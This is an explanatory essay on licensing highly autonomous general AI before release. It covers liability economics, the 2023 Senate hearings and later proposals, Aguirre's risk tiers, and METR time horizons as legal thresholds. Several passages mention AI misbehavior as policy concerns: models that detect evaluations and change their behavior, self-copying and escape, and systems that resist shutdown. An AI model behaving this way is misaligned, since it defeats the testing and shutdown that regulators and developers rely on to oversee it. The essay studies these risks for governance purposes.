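# Licensing highly autonomous general AI before release: proposals, agencies and legal limits

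## What a license is and how it differs from other ways of governing AI

Pre-deployment licensing of artificial intelligence is regulation that bars the release of certain AI systems until a public authority has approved them. Stricter versions also require approval before a company trains such a system or uses it internally. Governments already control new drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors in roughly this way. In 2023, witnesses at US Senate hearings on AI argued for licensing. Licensing proposals mainly concern systems that can do many kinds of work with little supervision.

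Suppose a company called Larkfield builds an AI product called Porter, and a small firm tells Porter to open an online shop in Portugal. Porter looks up the tax rules, writes the website, hires a translator and pays the suppliers. Porter runs on a model, a program whose behavior comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules programmers wrote. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a company cannot recall an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download.

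Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Early rules for them used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into setting a model's weights, to determine which models were covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. It instead defines a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best system on a broad set of capability tests.

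Porter is an AI agent, a model connected to tools such as a browser, a payment account and a place to run code, so it can act as well as answer questions. Autonomy is how far a system can plan and act toward a goal without a person directing or approving its steps. Generality is the range of tasks and domains it can handle competently. A chess engine plays whole games unaided but can do nothing else, while a chatbot that only answers questions may be very general but hardly autonomous. Porter is both autonomous and general, and the strictest proposals confine licensing to systems that combine these two properties with high capability.

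A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when pushed to perform at its best, including on harmful tasks such as breaking into a computer network. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring what it does, and guarding its weights against theft. A regulator needs evidence on both, because a model that can write working attack code may still be safe to sell if its safeguards stop outsiders from getting it to do so.

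### The parts of a license

Licensing begins with a law that bans the release of a system like Porter without permission. Larkfield then applies for permission with evidence that Porter is safe enough, and an agency judges the application against criteria set by the law or the agency's own rules. If the agency approves, it attaches conditions that last as long as the license. Larkfield might have to report serious incidents, keep the weights secure and go back to the agency before a major upgrade. The agency can suspend or revoke the license if Larkfield breaks the conditions or if new evidence shows that Porter is more dangerous than previously thought.

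The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies act, defines "licensing" to include denying, suspending, revoking and conditioning a license as well as granting one. It also defines "license" broadly, to include certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission", so the drafters of an AI bill cannot avoid the Act's licensing procedures just by calling the license something else.

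Lawyers also call such permissions "permits," and agencies review some permitted activities much more closely than others. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2016) distinguish specific permits from general permits. For a specific permit, the agency gathers facts about one applicant and writes terms for that applicant alone. For a general permit, the agency defines a category of activity in advance and lets those who fit it go ahead. A licensing law could require a specific permit for Porter and offer a general one for simpler agents that only sort invoices.

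Critics have long objected to the discretion this gives officials. The legal scholar Richard Epstein called the permit power an "enormous power in the state" and, according to the law-review site Jotwell, attacked permitting as a racket open to agency abuse. Biber and Ruhl, responding to Epstein, argue that much depends on choosing the right kind of permit for the activity.

The ban can also apply at different moments. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the term "approval regulation" for regimes in which a company must demonstrate safety before it may market a product. They consider requiring approval at three stages for AI: training a model, releasing its weights, and opening access through an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the company's own computers. Larkfield could get approval for API access but not for releasing the weights, because it can still switch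 Porter off if customers only have API access.

### Instruments that leave the decision with the company

Most other ways of governing AI let Larkfield decide for itself when to release Porter. Under a plain registration duty, Larkfield tells an agency that Porter exists and who built it, and can then go ahead with the release. Under a disclosure duty, it must publish or report its test results. A regulator may fine it for lying about them, but not for releasing a system with alarming results.

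Audits bring in an outside examiner. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) says that AI audits are typically ad hoc, are usually commissioned by the company under examination, and produce reports without legal force. Larkfield could still sell Porter after it failed an audit, and passing one would not guarantee that Porter operated lawfully. Certification goes a little further because a recognized body attests that Porter meets a standard, and customers may refuse to buy it without the certificate. Larkfield can still lawfully sell an uncertified Porter unless a statute makes the certificate compulsory, in which case the certificate is in effect a license. In voluntary testing, government experts examine Porter before release at Larkfield's invitation, and Larkfield may ignore their findings.

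Liability applies only after harm has occurred. If Porter empties a customer's bank account, the customer sues and a court decides whether Larkfield must pay. Under strict liability, Larkfield pays for any harm Porter causes. Under negligence, the more common rule, Larkfield pays only if the court finds that it took too little care.

A licensing regime can use all of these, for instance by requiring an audit as a condition of approval. But under a license requirement, Porter stays in the laboratory if the agency is too overworked or indifferent to act, whereas without one it ships. Supporters want that default because a mistake may be impossible to undo, and opponents dislike it because every delay has drawbacks, whether or not the product was dangerous.

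### When is permission better than a lawsuit?

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gave the standard framework for choosing between liability and regulation. It compared them on four factors: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

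Shavell (1983) sets out the reasoning most clearly in a companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm spends *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the firm can lose no more than its assets *y*, and it expects victims to sue with probability *q*, so it minimizes *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*. Whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the firm takes too little care.

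Some made-up numbers illustrate the gap. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars on care reduces the chance of a catastrophe to 1/(1 + *x*), that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that Larkfield is worth $10 billion. The best amount to spend is then $999 million, which leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000. Even if Larkfield were certain of being sued, it would spend only $99 million and leave a risk of 1 in 100. If it expected a 1 in 4 chance of being sued, it would spend $49 million and leave a risk of 1 in 50.

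Regulation removes that distortion, because the firm must meet a standard of care before it may act, but introduces another. The regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets a single standard suited to the average. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. A licensing agency that studies each applicant is in effect trying to gather the information that Shavell's regulator lacks.

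Of the four factors, knowledge seems at first to count against licensing Porter. Larkfield trained Porter and employs the people who have watched it fail, while the agency starts with an application. Liability leaves decisions about care to whoever understands the risk best, but it is less safe to assume that anyone understands the risk from Porter than the risk from a chemical plant. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an expert review, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly, so Larkfield's own tests may not show how Porter would behave once released. Shavell also extended his economic model to a regulator who knows something about the danger that firms do not, and found that regulation can then correct firms that underestimate it. A government might be in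 that position if it has intelligence about who is trying to build a pathogen, but not if it lacks the staff to interpret an evaluation.

Ability to pay favors licensing, and for the worst outcomes it seems the weightiest of the four considerations. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this can be true of large firms as well as individuals. The state could instead require developers to carry insurance, since a judgment-proof firm gains little by voluntarily insuring against damages it would never pay. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) adds two other remedies, minimum asset requirements and criminal penalties. The problem hardly arises for everyday errors. If Porter pays a supplier twice, Larkfield can refund the money, and the prospect of refunds gives it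 a decent incentive to fix the fault.

Larkfield's chance of escaping suit is another reason for licensing, though that chance depends on how the company releases Porter. Shavell's examples were health and environmental risks, where victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source or may each suffer too little to sue. If a stranger downloads Porter's weights, removes the safeguards and uses the system to rob a thousand small businesses, the victims may never learn that Porter was involved. If Porter runs only on Larkfield's computers, the company's logs make the harm much easier to trace. Economists' standard remedy for injurers who often escape suit is to raise the damages, so that a firm caught one time in four pays four times the harm. This does not help with a catastrophe, because the firm could not pay even the original damages.

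Liability costs less to administer than licensing, because courts and lawyers cost money only when something has gone wrong, whereas an agency must review every application, including those for systems that would never have hurt anyone. Liability's own expense reduces this advantage. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. The advantage also shrinks when there are fewer applicants. An agency that reviews only a handful of systems a year can examine each one closely, which is an argument for keeping the licensed class narrow.

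So two factors favor licensing and two do not, and how much each matters depends on the size of the harm. Lawsuits work reasonably well for Porter's billing errors but poorly for a disaster that would bankrupt Larkfield many times over. A government can also use both. In Shavell's model, combining a safety standard with liability is usually best, and the standard can then be lower than it would be alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier firms to exceed it. Liability adds nothing only where firms' assets are very small relative to the harm or lawsuits are very unlikely.

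This argument supports binding safety standards, but an agency could enforce those without licensing, by publishing rules, inspecting developers and fining those that break them. The case for requiring permission in advance also depends on the premise that acting after release would be too late. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer for a version of this premise, that loss of control makes it hard to limit the harm from an AI system once it exists but does not make it harder to direct development beforehand. The premise is strongest for open weights and for systems that might resist being shut down, and weaker for an agent that its maker can quickly switch off.

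### *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023)

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) works out where a license might fit in a wider scheme. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. The paper gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release.

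Their scheme had three building blocks. Governments and outside experts would develop safety standards. Registration and reporting duties, along with protection for whistleblowers, would let regulators see what developers were doing. The third block was a way to make developers comply, with options that included voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that could impose fines, and licensing, which was the most demanding. They thought self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient, but that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it might be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023.

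Anderljung and colleagues also thought that a license for release might not cover enough. Someone can steal a model before its release. Developers use new models internally and test them with small groups, so development and deployment are hard to separate, and some models may be used without ever being released to the public. A development license could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They found precedents in the special certificates for experimental aircraft and in the federal rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

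Much of their caution was about timing. Rules written too early could lock in immature methods, burden safety research along with other work, and strengthen the leading companies. An agency without enough expertise would depend on the firms it regulated. They therefore wanted the government to invest in standards, tests and staff before using the stricter tools.

Some of the facts behind that restraint have since changed. In 2023 they judged that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. By 2025 an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, as AAP reports, and criminals were using general-purpose systems in attacks. The evidence of danger they asked for has grown faster than the testing methods a licensing agency would need.

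## The 2023 Senate proposals and the testimony behind them

US senators had been discussing AI licenses for seven weeks when Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July 2023. The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three hearings that year, on May 16, July 25 and September 12. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. Both thought Congress had made a mistake by letting social media companies do as they pleased, and they didn't want to repeat it with AI. In September they released a joint framework for an AI law, and its first item was a licensing regime.

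### May 16: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for regulation at the first hearing, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. By offering registration as an alternative to licensing, he left open whether a company would need permission.

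Altman went further in person. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English, and Altman proposed three. First, a new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Second, safety standards would consist of specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Third, experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met those standards.

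Altman was vaguer about where the threshold should lie. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him for a definition, he said the easiest measure was training compute, though the figure would have to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by capabilities, and offhand he suggested the ability to change what a person believes or does and the ability to help create new biological agents. Under his proposal, models below the threshold would follow lighter rules so that startups, researchers and open-source developers could continue their work.

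The persuasion test might have applied to products already on sale. Earlier in the hearing, another witness had cited a study in which chatbots shifted their users' opinions. But Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across most kinds of mental work), not for what models could do in 2023.

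Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, noted that nobody can build a nuclear reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked the witnesses whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes. Graham liked licensing because an agency could punish a company by revoking its license, which could end its whole business. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

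Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, wanted a Cabinet-level organization with its own technical experts. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new drugs before anyone may sell them. A developer would have to explain why the system's benefits outweighed its harms and make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Qualified outside scientists would judge the case. The agency would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them.

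Altman's and Marcus's proposals would have required review of different systems, although the two men sounded as if they agreed. Marcus was worried about how many people a system would reach. He wanted outside review before any company released one to 100 million people, though the company might try it on a million or ten million first. A dangerous model with a few hundred customers might therefore need no approval under his rule. Altman's rule could allow a weak chatbot to give bad medical advice to half the country without approval.

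Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed regulating the technology itself. She proposed what she called "precision regulation," in which Congress would define the riskiest uses of AI, apply the strictest rules to those, and make companies assess the likely effects of their systems on the public. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorted AI products by level of risk. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency, she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. She allowed, when asked about licenses, that some tools might need them.

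Two senators pointed out weaknesses in Montgomery's approach. Hirono noted that one general tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses is hard to apply to its maker. Chris Coons of Delaware said the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. She later told Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency. Her approach suits a system that does one job, such as screening job applicants, but it works poorly for an agent like Porter, whose maker cannot list in advance what customers will ask it to do.

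Hawley objected that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. He proposed instead a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade and that current law had gaps, for instance on misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit was powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion. In Shavell's model, though, a threat of that size works only on a company with at least $100 billion in assets.

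The idea of an agency nonetheless had supporters in both parties. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, Booker, Richard Durbin of Illinois and Peter Welch of Vermont among them. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was warier at this stage. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

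### July 25: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Four days before the second hearing, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them unspecific and unenforceable, and said he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. The record of this hearing, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains much more about what a regulator would test.

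Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for a testing and auditing regime under which new models would have to pass a battery of safety tests before any public release. Outside testers and government security experts would take part, and either a new agency or an existing one could run it. This would be licensing in substance, because a model could not be released until it passed. Amodei called the arrangement "basically prior restraint". In American law, prior restraint is a government ban or permit requirement that stops speech before it happens.

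Amodei's urgency came from a six-month study by Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The study found that some of the steps require specialist knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of the day could supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from the models' progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that they would be able to supply all of it within two or three years, and he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. The forecast came from a company that makes such models, and senators had no independent measurement to compare it with.

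Amodei also gave a strong argument against relying on his own proposal. He said the science of testing was in its infancy, and developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely, which created the risk. Unless the government could measure the danger, he said, the regulatory system would be a "rubber stamp". He therefore wanted Congress to fund research on measurement and the regulator to have the power to recall a model after approval, because some dangerous models would pass. Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, since one company had apparently used graduate students for work that Anthropic had given to leading experts. Amodei agreed that the standard of expertise should be very high, but thought it more important that the tests could change as people learned which ones worked.

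Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, was the witness who asked for licenses by name in his opening statement. He wanted them for "people and organizations", with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, access for independent auditors, and restrictions on systems that posed unacceptable risks. Such a license resembles a medical license more than a drug approval, because it attaches to whoever does the work. He estimated that good regulation and liability could cut the chance of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of 100. He gave no derivation for this figure, which is best read as a strong opinion. Since some people would break any rule, he also wanted nonprofit laboratories to work on defenses. He urged governments to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models for anyone to download, since a bad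 actor could retrain one cheaply.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, but focused mostly on what happens after release. He proposed that regulators list unacceptable behaviors, such as breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. If a system did one of these things, its maker would have to take it off the market until the maker could show that the system would never do so again.

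Russell favored recalls because he thought no agency could match what the companies spent. By his figures, startups seeking general AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. A company that faced ruin from a recall, he argued, would spend its own money on understanding its systems. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, pointed out that consumers often ignore recalls and that an AI recall would need real enforcement. A recall also comes too late for an open-weight model, a gap Bengio wanted to close before release.

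### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates the two senators' outline to September 7. The outline was a set of headings for a bill they still had to write. In the version Senator Blumenthal's office published, the licensing section is a single paragraph.

The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It therefore combined Altman's approach with Montgomery's. Larkfield would have to register because of what Porter can do, while a small firm selling face-matching software to the police would have to register because of how its customers use the software.

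The verb is "register", although the heading refers to a licensing regime. The next sentence mentions "licensing requirements" that include registering information about models, and a later one refers to companies "seeking licenses". The law firm Crowell & Moring took this to mean that a company would have to both register and pursue a license, which is the natural reading. But the paragraph does not specify whether a company would need a license to train Porter, use it internally or release it.

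Larkfield would get its license on condition that it maintained four programs:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, meaning control over the data it collects and trains on
- reporting of adverse incidents

All four conditions concern what a company does, and none requires a model to achieve a particular result. Larkfield could run an excellent testing program, learn from it that Porter helps people break into hospital networks, and still meet every condition in the text. Altman and Amodei had both asked for tests that a model must pass. The framework either omitted such tests or left the oversight body to supply them.

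The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Taken literally, that covers applicants but not companies that already hold a license, though a bill could easily have fixed this. The body would also report on technical developments and on economic effects such as lost jobs. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law too. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff were meant to limit industry control of the agency and the "revolving door" of officials leaving to work for companies they had regulated. The rules responded to Hawley's complaint in May, but the framework gave no details, such as how long former officials would have to wait before taking such jobs.

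The other four parts did not depend on licensing. Victims could sue AI companies, and Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, would not apply to AI. Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose the limits and accuracy of their models, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents. Companies using AI for important decisions about people would have to tell them and offer human review. The right to sue probably mattered more to Hawley than licensing, since he had said in May that he expected agencies to fail.

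A regulator could not have run a licensing system on this text. It set no threshold, in computing power or capability, to separate a sophisticated model from an ordinary one. It had no pass mark, no deadline for a decision, and no rule for new versions of an approved model. It also did not mention suspending or revoking a license, the power that had first attracted Graham. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* welcomed the plan but asked for specific criteria in the legislative text. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, also wanted key elements defined before anyone licensed AI firms. Some vagueness is normal in an outline that asks for comments, but the hearings had not produced the missing numbers either. When pressed for a threshold, Altman had given two examples and offered to follow up later.

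### September 12: Smith, Dally and Hartzog

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, endorsed the framework five days later. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he asked Congress to require licenses for advanced models and for uses in high-risk scenarios, with an independent agency to oversee them. He also wanted "safety brakes", a way for people to shut off an AI that controls a system such as a power grid. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that he wanted licenses for cloud infrastructure providers.

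Smith was repeating a plan that Microsoft had published in May, nine days after the first hearing, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The blueprint proposed different rules for different layers of the technology. Existing laws and agencies would deal with most applications, while developers of the most capable models and the data centers that ran those models would need licenses. Licensing the data centers would give a regulator a second way to intervene, because no large facility could lawfully run a stolen or unapproved model. It would do little about models small enough to run on someone's own computer.

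William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, would have licensed much less. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing and certification, but said existing law covered many uses, and he dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. He also argued that no nation or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, so rules would not work without cooperation from other countries. By contrast, the earlier witnesses Altman and Amodei saw points of control. Altman thought the scarcity of competitive chips gave the United States the leverage to set international standards, and Amodei saw bottlenecks all along the supply chain. Dally may still be right, but his employer sold those chips around the world and had an obvious interest in the answer.

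Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, focused on consumers and citizens. He called transparency rules, bias testing and ethical principles half measures, because a company can comply with all of them and still keep its power over people. He wanted lawmakers to impose firm duties on companies, including a duty of loyalty to the people who rely on them, and to ban some practices outright. His criticism also applies to a license that only requires its holder to maintain programs and file reports.

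In July, Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a separate licensing bill, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act*. It would have created a commission to license the largest online platforms. The commission could have revoked the license of a company that repeatedly and egregiously broke the law, a power missing from the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. Because the license requirement depended on the size of the business, it could have applied to a platform with no advanced AI but not to a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

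### Did the incumbents want protection?

Durbin said in May that he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Many people suspected a motive: if a license cost millions of dollars, OpenAI and Microsoft could pay for it, but a new competitor might not be able to. Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, raised this concern, warning of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Booker was worried about how few companies controlled the technology. Altman replied that he saw danger in having a small number of leading developers, but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer of them to watch.

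Some evidence counts against the suspicion that these companies wanted licensing to keep out competitors. Altman volunteered that regulation could crush small companies, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. A threshold set at the frontier would have exempted nearly every startup in 2023, but not one that caught up with the leaders, which is the competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear. Microsoft's data center license is harder to defend, because Microsoft already owned the kind of data centers that would qualify. Still, the design has a safety rationale that doesn't depend on who proposed it, and the hearings don't show what the executives privately wanted.

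In March 2025, OpenAI advised the White House on its AI plans and asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. On May 8, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked him about a European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith also testified, and talked mainly about electricity, skills and selling American technology abroad.

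Anthropic had changed its position earlier, but by less. In July 2024 it wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large models, and objected to letting the state enforce safety rules before any harm had occurred. It preferred that companies write their own safety plans and answer in court if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. This differed greatly from Amodei's proposal that a model must pass a battery of tests before release. The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in 2026, which Politico published that October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

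These reversals fit badly with the simplest version of the suspicion, that OpenAI wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors. On that view, it had more reason to want licensing in 2025, when it had more competitors. A more likely explanation is that licensing, as Altman told Hirono, was meant for future systems, so in 2023 it would have had little immediate effect on OpenAI. Two years later the company was about to sell such systems, and every month of agency review would have meant a month of lost sales. The new administration also wanted fewer rules for AI.

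Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for federal testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

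## Which AI systems would need a license

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have covered "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" but did not define them. Other writers have since tried to define a narrow class by what the systems can do. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes putting the heaviest duties on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks these systems pose the most acute risks because they could replace people outright and would be very hard to control.

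### Aguirre's five tiers

Aguirre defines each property loosely, with examples:

- Strong autonomy means that a system performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". Self-driving cars and financial trading bots have it, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, does not.
- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks that nobody specifically trained the system for, and an ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
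- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. A general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies and GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties determines a system's risk tier, from RT-0 to RT-3, and a separate limit on computation creates RT-4.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No duty | No duty |
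| RT-1 | Strong in one | No duty | Depends on risk and use; may include an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety case and independent audits, with approval in every country where people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that risk stays below a set level, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
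| RT-4 | Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibition | Prohibition |

GPT-4, AlphaFold and a self-driving car would all be in RT-1, for different reasons. Porter would be in RT-3 if it worked at expert level. Systems in RT-2 and RT-3 need approval before release, but only RT-3 developers need permission to train. A legislature that wanted to license only the top tier could keep the RT-3 requirements and replace approval for RT-2 systems with a lighter duty, such as an audit.

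RT-4 is defined by caps on computation instead of by judgment. A developer could not exceed them, whatever its safety case, until countries agreed to raise them. Aguirre set one cap at 10^27 operations because no system had used that much by March 2025. The other is 10^20 operations a second, which by his rough conversion is the output of about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. His main text applies both caps to every model, so they would ban even a harmless weather model that crossed them. He accepts this because an inspector can count computation, but nobody can measure superintelligence in advance.

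The campaign group ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In a policy brief for governments, the group proposes three kinds of license, each required above a set amount of computation. The first would be required to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. At that level, Aguirre would require only a report of the computation used, unless the system's properties put it in a higher tier. ControlAI's threshold is easier to enforce because a developer knows before training whether it needs a license, but it also covers large models with little autonomy and misses small, highly autonomous ones. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks it needs more political will than his own plan.

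### Putting autonomy and generality into a legal test

A statute would need criteria that an examiner can measure. It could not simply copy Aguirre's definitions, because a company and a regulator could argue for years over what "significant human oversight" means.

The best-known candidate measure is the 50% time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish several times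 faster than people do.

METR updated the measure in November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, a rate that increases them tenfold in a year. A law that required a license above a horizon of 40 hours might cover one or two models when it passed and dozens a year later.

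The law would also have to name a success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, for the best public models of early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. A cutoff of eight hours would therefore cover these models if the law used the 50% rate, but not if it used 80%. Customers care about high success rates, but an attacker who can try ten times may be content with 10%. If the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 1/(1 + (*t*/12)^*k*), METR's two estimates make *k* equal to 2/3 and put the 10% horizon at about 324 hours, far beyond anything METR could measure reliably.

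Time horizon estimates for a single model are too rough for a sharp legal line. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR's older test had few tasks hard enough for the model. The human completion times behind the estimates are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time barely changed in that reanalysis, so the measure is much better for tracking a trend than for deciding whether one company needs a license. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026)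 also finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons may also be a poor measure of how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the tasks AI completes inside two leading companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Such a gap would make horizons a poor guide to whether Porter can run a shop. They are probably a better guide to whether it can break into a computer, because a machine can check the result of hacking, as it can with METR's tasks.

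A statute could instead base the license requirement on whether a person must approve consequential actions, such as payments, deletions or messages to strangers. An inspector can check this by using the product. Aguirre's liability rules contain a similar exception for "passive" AI, which can do very little without direct human involvement. But customers can often turn the approval setting off, and a shopkeeper who gets 200 requests an hour from Porter will soon approve them all. Drafters would also have to define "consequential", and a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look trivial.

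An agency could measure generality by testing a system in many subjects and counting those in which it matches experts. An average score works less well, because a system that excels at programming but knows no law can score the same as one that is fairly good at both. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. When it tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A test of breadth that used only questions with checkable answers would overstate how general these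 systems are. A developer could also leave a few subjects out of training to stay under the count that triggers a license.

### When the same model becomes more autonomous

Even a perfect test would classify a system only as it was when tested. Suppose Larkfield sells Porter's underlying model as a plain chatbot. A customer connects it to a browser and a payment account, gives it a file for keeping notes from day to day, and writes a short program that repeatedly prompts it for its next action. The chatbot can now run a shop, although its weights and training compute have not changed.

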